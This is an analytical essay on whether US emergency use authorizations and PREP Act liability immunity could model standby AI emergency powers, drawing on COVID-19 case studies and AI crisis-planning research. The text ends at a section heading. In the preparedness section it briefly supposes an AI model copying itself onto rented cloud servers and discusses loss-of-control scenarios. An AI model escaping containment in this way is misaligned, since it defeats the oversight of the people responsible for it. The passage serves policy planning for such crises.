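# Emergency Use Authorization and PREP Act Immunity as Models for AI Emergency Law

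## What are emergency use authorizations and PREP Act declarations, and why consider them for AI?

An emergency use authorization (EUA) is permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to use an unapproved medical product, or an approved one in an unapproved way, while an emergency declaration is in force. A PREP Act declaration is a statement by the US Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS), under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, that protects the people who make, distribute and administer such products from most lawsuits. Both concern medical countermeasures, which are drugs, vaccines, tests and devices used against a public health threat. HHS's *Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act* page describes the PREP Act declaration as independent of all other emergency declarations, including the one that allows EUAs. For COVID-19,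 the secretary issued the declaration for EUAs on February 4, 2020 and the one for immunity on March 10.

Congress had written both laws some fifteen years earlier, without knowing which disease they would be used for. That makes them relevant to AI, where legislators face a similar choice about how much of an emergency response to settle in advance. No one appears to have published a proposal to adapt both statutes for AI, so the comparison has to start from their text and track record.

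### The two rules that these laws suspend

The first rule is that a medical product may not be sold until the FDA approves it. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, the applicant must submit full reports of studies on whether the drug is safe and effective, along with its ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed labeling. The FDA then has 180 days, or longer if the applicant agrees, to approve the drug or offer a hearing. Because the studies must come before this review, the rule delays new products for new diseases the most. Vaccines and many medical devices need their own forms of approval under other provisions.

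The second rule is that an injured person may sue. In the United States, these suits fall mostly under state tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. *Products Liability* (2014), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, sorts the usual claims against manufacturers by type of defect: a manufacturing error in a single unit, a dangerous design across the whole product line, or a failure to warn. A successful plaintiff can recover medical expenses, lost earnings, compensation for pain, and sometimes punitive damages.

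A manufacturer can be liable for an injury its product causes even if it was careful. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and struck the user's forehead, and the Supreme Court of California held the manufacturer liable although the lower court had found no negligence. Many courts have since returned to a test closer to negligence for designs and warnings, weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk it would have removed. Doctors and pharmacists can also be sued if they administer a product negligently.

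A firm with a promising but barely tested vaccine therefore has two reasons not to sell it. Selling it is illegal, and even if it were legal, people could sue the firm over side effects that nobody had had time to find.

### Where the two laws came from

The federal government had already faced this problem in 1976, when a soldier in New Jersey died of influenza and officials set out to vaccinate the entire country. *FDA Emergency Use Authorization*, a short history from the Food and Drug Law Institute, recounts that millions of people received the vaccine, reports suggested that it might be causing Guillain-Barré syndrome (a nerve disorder), and the pandemic never came. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, the policy analysts who studied the affair, judged it a policymaking disaster. They also worried that officials would draw too simple a lesson and become afraid to move quickly.

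The anthrax letters of 2001 were the immediate cause of the EUA. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, Congress passed a first version in November 2003, for military emergencies only. The *Project BioShield Act of 2004* extended it to domestic and public health emergencies the following July, and the Congressional Research Service (2018) dates the power from that Act. BioShield also called for $5.6 billion to buy and stockpile countermeasures, including vaccines that had not been fully tested. The stockpile would have been of little use without a lawful way to give its contents to patients, which the new authority provided. According to FDLI, legislators were thinking much more about bioterrorism than about a natural pandemic, but officials have used the power most in a natural pandemic.

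The PREP Act added immunity on December 30, 2005, amid fears of avian flu. Supporters argued that companies would not supply hastily tested products without protection from lawsuits. Opponents thought the law favored the drug industry over the people its products might injure, and Senate Democrats called the shield a "Christmas present to the drug industry" that left ordinary people with coal. The underlying question was who should bear the loss when a rushed product hurts a few people and helps many. *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (2022), a Congressional Research Service report, says Congress judged that immunity was necessary to get potentially life-saving products developed and used.

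Both laws now allow action before an emergency occurs. A PREP declaration has always been available for a "credible risk" of a future emergency. The health secretary's own route to an EUA originally required an actual public health emergency, but Congress amended the law in 2013 so that a significant potential for one is enough. The same amendments, which the FDA's *Summary of PAHPRA's MCM Provisions* sets out, let federal, state and local governments position products in advance while approval or authorization is pending. In 2017 Congress added military threats beyond the original biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. The reach of an emergency law depends heavily on how its trigger is worded, and Congress reworked the EUA's trigger in 2004, 2013 and 2017.

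### Permission, immunity and prohibition

Both statutes are examples of a standby regime, meaning legal powers, permissions or immunities that legislators enact before an emergency and that stay inactive until a stated trigger is met. Such a regime can contain three quite different instruments, and much of the analysis for AI depends on distinguishing them.

Section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the EUA provision, supplies a *permission*, meaning that it lifts a ban. It allows the FDA to authorize a product "notwithstanding" the approval requirements, on weaker evidence than ordinary approval requires. The section expressly gives the secretary no authority to make anyone carry out an activity that an authorization has made lawful, though the sole manufacturer of an authorized product must report if it does not intend to act on the authorization.

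The PREP Act provides *immunity*, which removes a liability. Once a declaration covers a countermeasure, the Act's covered persons are immune from suit under federal and state law for losses connected with its use, with a narrow exception for willful misconduct. Immunity does not make a product lawful to sell. A pandemic product generally qualifies for immunity only if the FDA has approved, licensed or authorized it, so in practice the two statutes are used together.

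Neither statute is mainly a tool for *prohibition*, meaning imposing a ban. The FDA can revoke an EUA, but the product then falls back under the general ban on unapproved products, and that ban stops the sales. The PREP Act mentions in passing a mandatory recall "called for in the declaration," in a clause of the U.S. Code providing that such a recall does not count as an FDA enforcement action. That is weak support for a power to withdraw products. When federal officials want a dangerous medical product off the market against its maker's wishes, they use seizures, injunctions and recalls under other provisions.

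AI starts from the opposite position, because a US developer mostly needs no license to release a model. An emergency permission would therefore have far fewer restrictions to lift, and revoking it would not restore a general ban. If officials wanted to speed up an AI safeguard, such as a filter, monitor, access limit or software patch that reduces harm from AI, the obstacle might be a specific legal restriction or a fear of lawsuits. The medical statutes offer some guidance on both. Officials might instead want a rollback, in which a company replaces a deployed model with an earlier version or removes some of its capabilities. Forcing an unwilling company to do this would take a prohibition, and the medical statutes offer the least guidance on prohibitions. The restrictions that the US government placed on two AI models in June 2026 fall into this category.

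### The case for preparing AI powers early

An AI incident can unfold in hours or days, while legislation takes months or years. The timescale for AI incidents is more a planning assumption than a measurement, but it is reasonable because a model that copied itself onto rented cloud servers could spread about as fast as it could rent them. There is firmer evidence that legislation is slow. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023 (Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality*, 2026), and after the anthrax letters it took about two years to pass even the military version of the EUA. Officials will therefore probably have to handle an AI emergency with the legal authority they already hold when it begins.

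In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much of a crisis response a government could improvise. They wrote crisis scenarios in four classes (loss of control over AI, concentration of power, and the use of AI in biological and in cyber attacks), chosen for variety rather than likelihood. They then listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability and scenario, raters judged, among other things, whether a generally competent government could field the capability in time without having specifically prepared it. For all but one of the capabilities they rated, the overall answer was no. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control, at an estimated 62%, compared with 36% for cyber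 attacks, where existing institutions could absorb more of the crisis.

These ratings are very provisional. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The researchers did the rating themselves because they had no outside panel of experts, and they describe the collection as "arguably underpowered." They also chose the more severe scenario when several fitted a slot, and when rating a capability they assumed that the others it relies on were missing. Both conventions probably tilt the result towards preparation. The count of twelve out of thirteen is best taken as a demonstration of the method rather than a measurement of any government's readiness.

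A capability in this sense takes more than a law. A statute can give a government the authority to cut a model off from its servers, but the government also needs people who can find the servers and a working relationship with the company that owns them. Mengesha and colleagues leave open when a government should act, which the drafter of a standby law has to decide.

The broader argument for early preparation does not depend on the pilot. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, assume that AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what risks it will bring. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful, flexible authorities all take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will start too late. They want governments to build that capacity now and hold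 off on heavy regulation. Their suggested tools include rules that take effect only when a specified condition occurs.

Winter and Bullock also give a good example of how a rule written early can go wrong. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind its leading system. They conclude that legislators should generally leave such definitions to an agency that can update them. They accept that the tradeoff is giving an unelected body a good deal of power over an important technology.

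Chatham House, the London policy institute, makes a similar case from earlier crises in a March 2026 report. Governments in a crisis tend to use mechanisms that already exist, so the report recommends that negotiators draft "off-the-shelf" measures in calm conditions and keep them ready. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. A US-led draft existed years before countries had the political will to adopt the amendment, and they reached agreement faster because of it. To work, such a draft needs a fixed scope and fixed main obligations, parts that can be adjusted to the actual crisis, and an existing body to enforce it.

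At the national level, Chatham House goes further and proposes contingency powers, including temporary restrictions on how AI systems operate, that would take effect automatically under pre-defined conditions and remain subject to judicial limits. Under both medical statutes, by contrast, the secretary may act once the conditions are met but does not have to.

The two arguments for preparation differ on emergency powers of this kind. Winter and Bullock deliberately left a radical expansion of emergency authority out of their proposals, because a government could use it to entrench itself or punish its opponents. They point to the dispute between the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, in which, as they see it, officials used powers meant for wartime and foreign adversaries against a domestic firm over a contract negotiation. They concede that in a real emergency, one might want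 officials to be able to exclude a company from supply chains or force it to modify a model. Bullock (2026), restating the case in July, says he cannot promise that nobody will abuse new authorities.

That worry applies most to prohibitions. A standby permission or immunity gives officials less to use against a company they dislike, and Winter and Bullock themselves favor a modest protection of this type, a safe harbor from antitrust law for AI companies that share safety information. But an immunity disadvantages the people who could otherwise have sued.

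## How does the FDA authorize an unapproved product in an emergency?

Before the FDA can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), a cabinet secretary must determine that a threat exists, and the health secretary must declare that it justifies emergency authorizations. A company or government body then asks for an EUA, and the FDA decides whether the product meets the legal criteria. An EUA does not itself give anyone immunity from lawsuits.

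### The determination and the declaration

The U.S. Code allows four kinds of determination, by three cabinet secretaries:

- The Secretary of Homeland Security can find a domestic emergency with a heightened risk of attack by a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent.
- The Secretary of Defense can find a military emergency with a heightened risk of such an attack on US forces, or of an attack with some other agent that poses an imminent and specific threat to their lives.
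- The health secretary can find a public health emergency that involves a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent, and that affects national security or the health and security of US citizens living abroad.
- The Secretary of Homeland Security can identify a "material threat" under the Public Health Service Act, if it is serious enough to affect national security or citizens abroad.

Officials can base any of the emergency findings on a significant potential for an emergency, not just an actual one. They had used all four routes by 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Use Authorization and FDA’s Related Authorities* (2018). COVID-19 qualified under the health secretary's route because a virus is a biological agent, whether or not anyone released it on purpose. An earthquake would not qualify, even if hospitals badly needed an unapproved device.

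Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act also gives the health secretary a more general power to declare a public health emergency. The secretary used it for COVID-19 on January 31, 2020, but that declaration did not allow any EUAs, according to the FDA's *Summary of Process for EUA Issuance*. Before the 2013 amendments, the secretary had to declare a section 319 emergency before allowing EUAs, according to *Public Health Emergency Determinations to Support an Emergency Use Authorization*, a page from ASPR, HHS's preparedness office.

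After any of the four determinations, the FDA can issue EUAs only if the health secretary declares that circumstances justify them, even when another official, such as the Secretary of Defense, made the determination. After a military determination, the health secretary has 45 days to decide whether to make a declaration. One declaration can support many EUAs, such as those for a series of diagnostic tests, as long as each product meets the criteria separately. Neither the determination nor the declaration requires evidence about a particular product, so officials can complete both before a product exists.

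### What the FDA has to conclude

The FDA's guidance for applicants, *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), anticipated that many requests would come from government bodies rather than companies. This was partly true during COVID-19, when the agency issued the EUAs for hydroxychloroquine and convalescent plasma to offices within HHS, according to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization* list. A request should describe the product and its intended use, the evidence for it, the gaps in that evidence, the factories, the stock on hand and any approved alternatives. In a fast-moving emergency, the FDA will accept data in whatever form the applicant can provide, but an incomplete request may take longer to review or be refused. The agency ranks requests by factors such as the seriousness of the disease and the amount of product available, and it can decline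 to review a request.

To grant a request, the FDA must conclude that the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease, which is rarely in doubt. It must also reach conclusions about the product's effectiveness, the balance of its benefits and risks, and the alternatives to it. If time allows, the FDA consults the heads of the National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and HHS's preparedness office.

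The FDA describes the evidence of effectiveness needed for an EUA as a lower level than approval requires. Approval calls for full study reports, while an EUA requires only that it be "reasonable to believe" that the product "may be effective," based on the totality of the evidence, including well-controlled trials "if available." Laboratory results, animal studies, case reports and uncontrolled trials can all count, and for some devices the agency may accept bench testing alone. The FDA expects an applicant that relies on animal studies to show how the animals' doses relate to the doses people would get.

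The product's known and potential benefits must also outweigh its known and potential risks. The FDA can therefore count benefits that have not yet been demonstrated, but it must also count risks that have not yet been observed. It judges safety data in light of how dangerous the disease is and what alternatives exist, so it might accept a side effect in an anthrax treatment that it would not accept in a cold remedy.

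Finally, there must be no adequate, approved and available alternative. Ordinary approval has no such test, so a company can win approval for the tenth drug against the same disease. The FDA interprets the test quite generously for applicants. An approved drug is not "available" if there is too little of it to meet the need, and it may not be "adequate" if some patients are allergic to it, if small children cannot swallow the tablets, or if the agent may be resistant to it. The alternative must also be approved for the same use. When the FDA considered the first COVID-19 vaccine, it had approved remdesivir only as a treatment, so there was no approved way to prevent the disease.

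The statute sets these questions but not how much evidence is enough, and in October 2020 the FDA interpreted "may be effective" to require something much closer to proof for COVID-19 vaccines. Officials expected to give a vaccine to millions of healthy people, who had less to gain from an uncertain product than a dying patient would. According to the FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020), the agency wanted a large placebo-controlled trial to show efficacy of at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. It also wanted at least half the participants to have two months of follow-up after their last dose. Harmful immune reactions to vaccines generally begin within six weeks, and two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last.

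### The letter, its conditions and its end

If the FDA grants the request, it sends the applicant a letter that states which disease the product may be used against, summarizes the agency's conclusions and sets conditions. For an unapproved product, some conditions are mandatory to the extent practicable in the emergency. Health workers and recipients must be told that the authorization is for emergency use, what the significant benefits and risks are, and how much about them is unknown. Recipients must also be told that they may refuse the product and what the consequences of refusing are. The FDA must arrange for adverse events to be reported and require the manufacturer to keep records. For a new use of an approved product, only the requirements to inform health workers and recipients are mandatory.

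Using a product within the terms of an EUA does not legally count as a clinical investigation, so the FDA does not require the formal informed consent that a trial participant would give. Recipients get a short fact sheet instead.

Beyond the compulsory conditions, the agency can decide who distributes the product, who administers it and who receives it. The letter the FDA (2020) sent Pfizer on December 11, 2020 set more than twenty conditions. Pfizer had to distribute doses as the government directed, submit quality test results for each lot at least 48 hours before distribution, file monthly safety reports and conduct new observational studies. It could not change its manufacturing process without the FDA's agreement, and its advertising had to state clearly that the agency had not approved the vaccine. The FDA waived some ordinary requirements, including individual prescriptions, but kept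 its manufacturing standards, which it could also have relaxed.

Whether an EUA overrides state law is less settled. The FDA believes that an EUA's terms override any different or additional state requirement, such as a rule on who may dispense a medicine. Section 564 has no clause to that effect, so the agency relies on the general principle that state law gives way when it obstructs the purpose of a federal law.

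An EUA can change substantially after the FDA issues it. By January 2023, the FDA had reissued Pfizer's letter 19 times and expanded the authorization from people aged 16 and over to include infants as young as six months. The agency must review each EUA periodically. If an EUA lasts more than a year, the agency must also explain to the company in writing what is preventing full approval and what each side should do about it.

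The FDA may revise or revoke an EUA if the emergency has passed, if the product no longer meets the criteria, or for other public health or safety reasons. Possible reasons in its guidance include bad inspection results, reports of injuries, new evidence that the product does not work, and a request from the company. Because the criteria include the lack of an alternative, full approval of a rival product can also remove the basis for an EUA. One of the shorter EUAs was for the antibody drug bamlanivimab. The FDA issued it on November 9, 2020, authorized a combination with a second antibody the following February, and revoked the authorization for bamlanivimab alone on April 16, 2021.

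Patients already taking a product may continue after a revocation if their doctor finds it necessary. An EUA also lapses when the declaration behind it ends. *HHS Terminates COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorization Declarations* (Rhoades and Valcarcel, 2026) reports that HHS has given a year's notice that this will happen for COVID-19 drugs and biological products.

### What officials can settle before an emergency

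The developer of a promising product can send the FDA its results, manufacturing information and draft fact sheets before any declaration, in what the agency calls a pre-EUA submission. FDA staff review the material and respond. Once that work is complete, the FDA says it can issue an EUA "within hours or days." The review does not indicate whether the agency will eventually authorize the product, and it does not replace trials aimed at full approval.

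The FDA can also issue the EUA itself before an emergency happens, if there is a declaration based on a potential emergency or a material threat. Health workers could then use the product on the first day of the emergency without asking the FDA again. But the criteria are the same as during an emergency, and the FDA expects only fairly mature products to meet them, except in the most catastrophic scenarios. It may also end an early EUA if the developer stops working towards approval, because it does not want companies to treat an EUA as the end goal.

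Before 2013, shipping an unapproved drug to a government stockpile could break the law. Section 564B, added that year, allows governments and their agents to position unapproved products in advance, provided the products are "held and not used" until the FDA approves them, authorizes them or permits their use in research. The section does not cover companies acting for themselves. It also does not guarantee that the FDA will ever permit use, and the agency warns that a product without proof of proper storage might not qualify for an EUA.

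Section 564A covers products the FDA has already approved. According to the U.S. Code's *Emergency use of medical products*, the agency can extend the expiration dates of particular lots, relax manufacturing and storage rules, and allow staff to hand out a medicine without individual prescriptions. HHS can also issue emergency instructions through the CDC.

Before 2013, the lack of these allowances caused real trouble. Doxycycline, for example, is an approved antibiotic for people who have inhaled anthrax spores. Officials worried that instructions departing from its label would break the law, and that everyone involved would therefore lose PREP Act protection. The FDA sometimes issued a full EUA for an approved drug against a disease the drug was already approved for. Section 564A made this unnecessary, but it does not cover using a drug for diseases outside its approval.

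How much officials can settle in advance depends on the threat. For anthrax, they can choose the drug, store it, extend its shelf life, write the instructions and arrange mass dispensing years ahead. In the emergency itself, they have little left to determine except whether an attack has happened and who was exposed. For a new disease, there may be no product to review or store. Congress has specified who decides and what they must consider, but they can't know whether a product works, or for whom, until someone tests it.

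### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine

COVID-19 was a threat of this second type. The health secretary made the determination on February 4, 2020, and issued a first declaration in the same document. But a separate declaration for drugs and biological products, which the secretary issued on March 27, covered the vaccine. The first trial participants enrolled in April.

Phase 3, the final and largest stage of testing, began in late July. In September, Pfizer expanded it from 30,000 participants to 44,000, Roll Call reported. An interim analysis in November found the vaccine 90% effective, and the final analysis found it 95% effective, according to NPR's *Pfizer Asks FDA To Approve Its COVID-19 Vaccine For Emergency Use* (2020). Arthur (2020), in *Pfizer submits EUA request for COVID-19 vaccine*, dates the final result to November 18. By then the companies had their two months of safety data, and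 they filed the EUA request on November 20.

| Period in 2020 | Days | What filled them |
|---|---|---|
| February 4 to March 27: determination to declaration | 52 | Law |
| March 27 to November 20: declaration to request | 238 | Developing and testing the vaccine |
| November 20 to December 11: request to authorization | 21 | Almost entirely the FDA's review of the evidence |

The 52 days that the legal steps took probably caused no delay, because the vaccine had not yet reached its first trial participant. Manufacturing also began before the FDA authorized the vaccine. Pfizer (2020) expected to make up to 50 million doses by the end of the year and to start distribution within hours of an authorization.

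The FDA spent most of the last 21 days on substantive review. According to Fink (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization Overview and Considerations for COVID-19 Vaccines*, its reviewers checked the integrity of the trial data, verified Pfizer's analyses and ran their own, examined manufacturing information, revised the fact sheets and sent the company repeated questions. The main result was clear, with 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in a placebo group of almost the same size, so vaccinated people fell ill about one-twentieth as often. The FDA promised "hours or days" on the assumption that it would have seen the data beforehand, but here the decisive data ran to November 14, less than a week before the request.

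Part of the three-week wait came from the FDA's choice to hold a meeting of its outside vaccine advisers, which Section 564 does not require. On the day Pfizer filed, the agency scheduled the meeting for December 10 (Oakes, 2020, *Pfizer files EUA for COVID vaccine; FDA sets adcomm for 10 December*), which made an earlier decision unlikely. The advisers voted 17 to 4, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks for people aged 16 and over, and the FDA signed the letter the next day.

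Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine before the United States did, according to Fortune's *Pfizer’s COVID-19 vaccine is first to win U.S. approval* (2020). In the British rollout, two people with a history of severe allergic reactions had another soon after vaccination. The trials had produced no such case. The FDA learned from the British cases, and the American fact sheets warned of the risk from the start.

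The requirement for two months of follow-up was a more contentious choice. The FDA published it amid reports that the White House had blocked stricter guidance (RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020)), and the requirement probably ruled out an authorization before the presidential election (CBS News' *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*). That month, two senior FDA vaccine officials defended the approach in a medical journal, arguing that public confidence would depend on the rigor of the criteria, including the length of follow-up (Krause and Gruber's *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines* (2020)). The advisers broadly agreed that the evidence should meet at least this standard, and some thought two months was too short, according to slides from the FDA (2020). If Pfizer would otherwise have filed on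 its interim result, the rule caused a delay of less than three weeks.

Authorization also put the rest of the trial at risk, because participants who had received the placebo could now leave to get the vaccine. Each departure weakened the comparison that would show how long protection lasted. The FDA held that an EUA was not in itself a reason to end the blinded trial or offer the vaccine to everyone in the placebo group, but it could not make people stay. It asked applicants to plan for these losses. The FDA fully approved the vaccine on August 23, 2021.

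## How much time has emergency authorization saved, and where has it failed?

Emergency authorization probably saved several months for COVID-19 vaccines and drugs, although most of the speedup in trials had other causes. It also failed, both by being too strict and by being too lax. In February 2020 the FDA's authorization rules helped keep laboratories from testing patients. By the end of March the agency had authorized a drug that did not work and opened the market to antibody tests it had not reviewed.

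### How many authorizations, and how fast

The FDA issued few EUAs before 2020. FDLI counts 22 for the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic. The Petrie-Flom Center (2020), a health law center at Harvard, counted 38 for Zika, Ebola, MERS and avian influenza combined, all for diagnostic tests. By September 2023, the FDA had issued 619 for COVID-19, according to its *MCMi Program Update FY2023*. Of these, 531 were for tests on samples such as blood or saliva, 63 for other devices, 21 for drugs and biological treatments, and 4 for vaccines. The total includes EUAs that have since ended, and it understates the number of products because one "umbrella" EUA could cover many masks or ventilators.

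About six in seven COVID-19 EUAs were for tests, and fewer than one in a hundred were for vaccines. Any judgment of the system based on the vaccines therefore reflects only a small fraction of its authorizations.

The best figures on review times for tests come from *COVID-19* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO used FDA data and interviewed officials and associations whose members develop tests. For medicines, *Comparison of regulatory approval system for medicines in emergency* (Edo, Kawano and Maeda, 2024) uses regulators' public records to follow 23 products that received EUAs by July 2023. *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration* covers four vaccines, three of which the FDA authorized.

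| Product | FDA review | Other regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Tests (average) | 3 days in March 2020; 65 days by December 2021 | Not compared |
| Medicines (median) | 64.5 days | Japan 37.5, EU 33, UK 14 |
| Vaccines (median) | 21 days | EU 22, Canada 84 |

Edo and colleagues estimate that an ordinary drug review takes about a year, so the EUA shortened this stage substantially. But a backlog can quickly use up the time saved, as the figures for COVID-19 tests show. The FDA received nearly 3,400 requests for these tests by the end of 2021. The division responsible handles about 100 test applications in a typical year, an official said in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022). The agency increased its reviewing staff from 60 to 180, and reviews of devices unrelated to COVID-19 slowed as a result.

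Many of the requests were also poor. One lead reviewer estimated that 80% needed revision. Among developers who answered the inspector general's survey, 20 of the 22 who had been through both an EUA and a regular device approval got their first COVID-19 test authorized, compared with 64 of the 159 who had no experience with the FDA. Experience with the FDA may not have caused this difference, since experienced companies probably also make better tests, but reviewers also said that newcomers needed much more help.

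Comparisons between countries need some care because the medians cover different sets of products. The FDA authorized all 23 medicines, while Japan, the EU and the UK each authorized 12 to 14. Review times also depend on when companies apply. Canada's vaccine reviews took four times as long as those in the United States, but companies applied in Canada 65 days earlier on average, and Canada authorized Pfizer's vaccine two days before the FDA did.

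### The missing tests of February 2020

Before the pandemic, a hospital or public health laboratory could generally design its own test and use it on patients without asking the FDA. The agency regarded these laboratory-developed tests as medical devices, which legally need its approval, but it mostly chose not to enforce the requirement. However, FDA officials told GAO that they had expected laboratories to get EUAs in six earlier emergencies, because inaccurate tests could undermine the response. So when the health secretary issued the declaration for COVID-19 tests on February 4, 2020, laboratories that wanted to use their own tests had to apply for an EUA first.

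The CDC got its EUA that same day, one day after completing its request. This was the usual pattern, since the CDC is often the first US body to obtain samples of a new virus, and the FDA expected its test to cover the country's early needs. The CDC soon made the test available to 115 laboratories. The HHS Office of Inspector General reconstructed what happened next from FDA documents and interviews, though it did not independently verify what the agency told it:

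- On February 10, the CDC told the FDA that ten public health laboratories were having trouble with N3, one of the test's four components. Two days later the number was 26. Some laboratories also had problems with a second component.
- On February 21, after media reports that few laboratories were testing, the FDA asked the CDC for figures. Only seven public health laboratories were using the test. The CDC said that these seven, with its own facilities in Atlanta, were meeting the nation's needs. The FDA also learned that the CDC had not yet confirmed the cause of the fault, and sent an official to its laboratories, who concluded that the design was sound and that contamination during manufacturing was to blame.
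- On February 24, the Association of Public Health Laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests.
- On February 26, the FDA allowed laboratories to leave out N3, which the test did not need in order to detect the new virus.
- On February 29, the FDA announced that qualified laboratories could start using their own tests once they had validated them and notified the agency. They then had 15 business days to request an EUA.

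Seven laboratories had used the new policy within a week, 65 by late March, and 245 by May 11. The supply of CDC-designed tests also recovered, as contractors released more than a million in the first week of March.

The FDA slowed testing by enforcing the ban on tests without an EUA, not by taking too long to review them, since the CDC's EUA took a day. Enforcement left the country dependent on one test, and when that test failed, laboratories could not simply use their own, as they might have done in ordinary times. Emergency authorization can have this effect wherever people have been acting without permission, because once there is a procedure for getting permission, it is natural to require everyone to use it. Section 564 did not force the FDA to enforce the ban, and the agency changed course on February 29 without any change in the statute.

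The FDA has a reasonable defense. It told GAO that no developer except the CDC sent it validation data from patients until the end of February, so it had no finished requests to hold up. Developers needed samples of the virus to validate their tests, and samples were scarce. In mid- to late February, only certain developers, such as those qualified to handle live virus, could get them. Most others had to wait until mid- to late March. Of the survey respondents who had tried to obtain validation material, 77% said getting it was at least somewhat challenging.

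But the shortage was partly due to how much evidence the FDA wanted. On February 29 it also reduced the number of patient samples it recommended and accepted more "contrived" samples, which laboratories make by adding viral material to human specimens. One developer told the inspector general that before then "the obstacles were so high that we could not apply." Many laboratories did not know they could seek an EUA. The FDA normally dealt with test developers rather than the laboratories using their tests, which is also why it took so long to notice that the CDC's test was barely in use.

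No source estimates how much delay the requirement caused. It was at most the 25 days between the declaration and the new policy, and the lack of samples would have held most laboratories back for much of that time anyway. A fair guess is that the best-equipped laboratories lost a week or two. Even that delay was harmful in February 2020, when the virus was spreading largely undetected.

Problems soon appeared under the new policy, giving some support to the FDA's original worry. Of the first seven laboratories to use it, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with design or validation. The FDA later analyzed 125 EUA requests for laboratory-developed tests and found design or validation problems in 82. It worked with the laboratories to fix them, but patients had already been getting results from some of these tests for weeks or months, and nobody knows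 how many of those results were wrong.

### Hydroxychloroquine

On March 28, 2020, the FDA issued its first EUAs for COVID-19 treatments, covering hydroxychloroquine and the closely related chloroquine. Both were old drugs approved for other diseases, including malaria. According to the law review article *Assessing COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (Parasidis, Berman and Zettler, 2021), there was very little evidence that they worked against COVID-19. A randomized pilot study of thirty people had found little or no effect, and a second study, of thirty-six people, was not randomized. Officials already knew that the drugs could cause serious heart rhythm problems.

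President Trump had publicly promoted the drugs nine days earlier. The formal request came from BARDA, the HHS office that funds countermeasure development, then directed by Rick Bright. In a whistleblower complaint, Bright said that the administration had put relentless and improper pressure on the FDA, and that BARDA made the request only because he had been told to. He also said he had pursued an EUA to prevent a planned nationwide program that would have made the drugs much more widely available. If so, the EUA may have been the more cautious of the two options officials were seriously considering.

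Over the next eleven weeks, new evidence indicated that the recommended doses were unlikely to have an antiviral effect, and later studies did not reproduce early reports that treated patients shed less virus. Most importantly, a large randomized trial in hospital patients found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths, shorten stays or prevent the need for a ventilator. Reports of heart problems also continued. The FDA revoked the EUAs on June 15.

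Some of the risk was therefore known from the start. There was almost no evidence of benefit at first, and the main change was that a good trial later found no benefit. The loose "may be effective" standard did little to help officials resist the pressure. The harm from the EUAs is hard to isolate because doctors could already prescribe both drugs for COVID-19 without an EUA.

The FDA had far better evidence when it authorized remdesivir on May 1. Two days earlier, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had released preliminary results from a trial of more than 1,000 hospital patients. Survivors recovered in eleven days on remdesivir and fifteen on a placebo, but the difference in deaths was not statistically significant. The FDA applied the same legal standard to both drugs within five weeks, which suggests that the standard does little to determine how much evidence the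 agency requires.

### Antibody tests without review

Antibody tests look for signs of a past infection and cannot diagnose a current one. The FDA expected them to be useful mainly to researchers, and its reviewers were already overwhelmed by diagnostic tests, so on March 16, 2020, it let developers sell antibody tests without ever seeking an EUA. Developers had to validate the tests themselves, notify the agency and include certain information with the product. Only some laboratories were supposed to use the tests.

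By the end of April, 164 commercial antibody tests were on the market. Many were inaccurate, and some came with false claims that they could diagnose COVID-19 or that the FDA had approved them. People were using the tests, or thinking of using them, for much more than research. In early May, when it had reviewed only 12 tests, the FDA gave commercial manufacturers ten business days to request an EUA.

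By then the FDA had arranged for the National Cancer Institute to test the products independently. FDA officials believed this was the first time the US government had formally tested such diagnostics and used the results in regulatory decisions. About two-thirds of the requests the FDA evaluated lacked adequate performance data. By July 2021 it had removed 268 commercial antibody tests from its list of tolerated tests. Not all of them were necessarily bad, since it also removed tests whose makers had missed the deadline. Two senior officials later called the March policy "flawed."

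The FDA's error with hydroxychloroquine was a bad authorization, but for antibody tests it had waived authorization altogether. It had considered the risk that people would use the tests for diagnosis, and it tried to prevent this with labels and limits on who could run them. It had much less idea how many bad tests would arrive once nobody was checking them.

The FDA was also slow to end its waivers for other tests. By autumn 2020, when it had authorized nearly 300 tests, officials thought the risks of leaving others unreviewed were beginning to outweigh the benefits, but the agency did not start phasing out the waivers until November 2021. In September 2021, GAO counted 370 unreviewed tests that the FDA was still tolerating, although the agency did not know how many were in use. One antibody test had been on the list of tolerated tests for 359 days before the FDA declined to authorize it.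 GAO recommended that the FDA decide in advance when such waivers should begin and end, and HHS agreed.

### What made the vaccines fast

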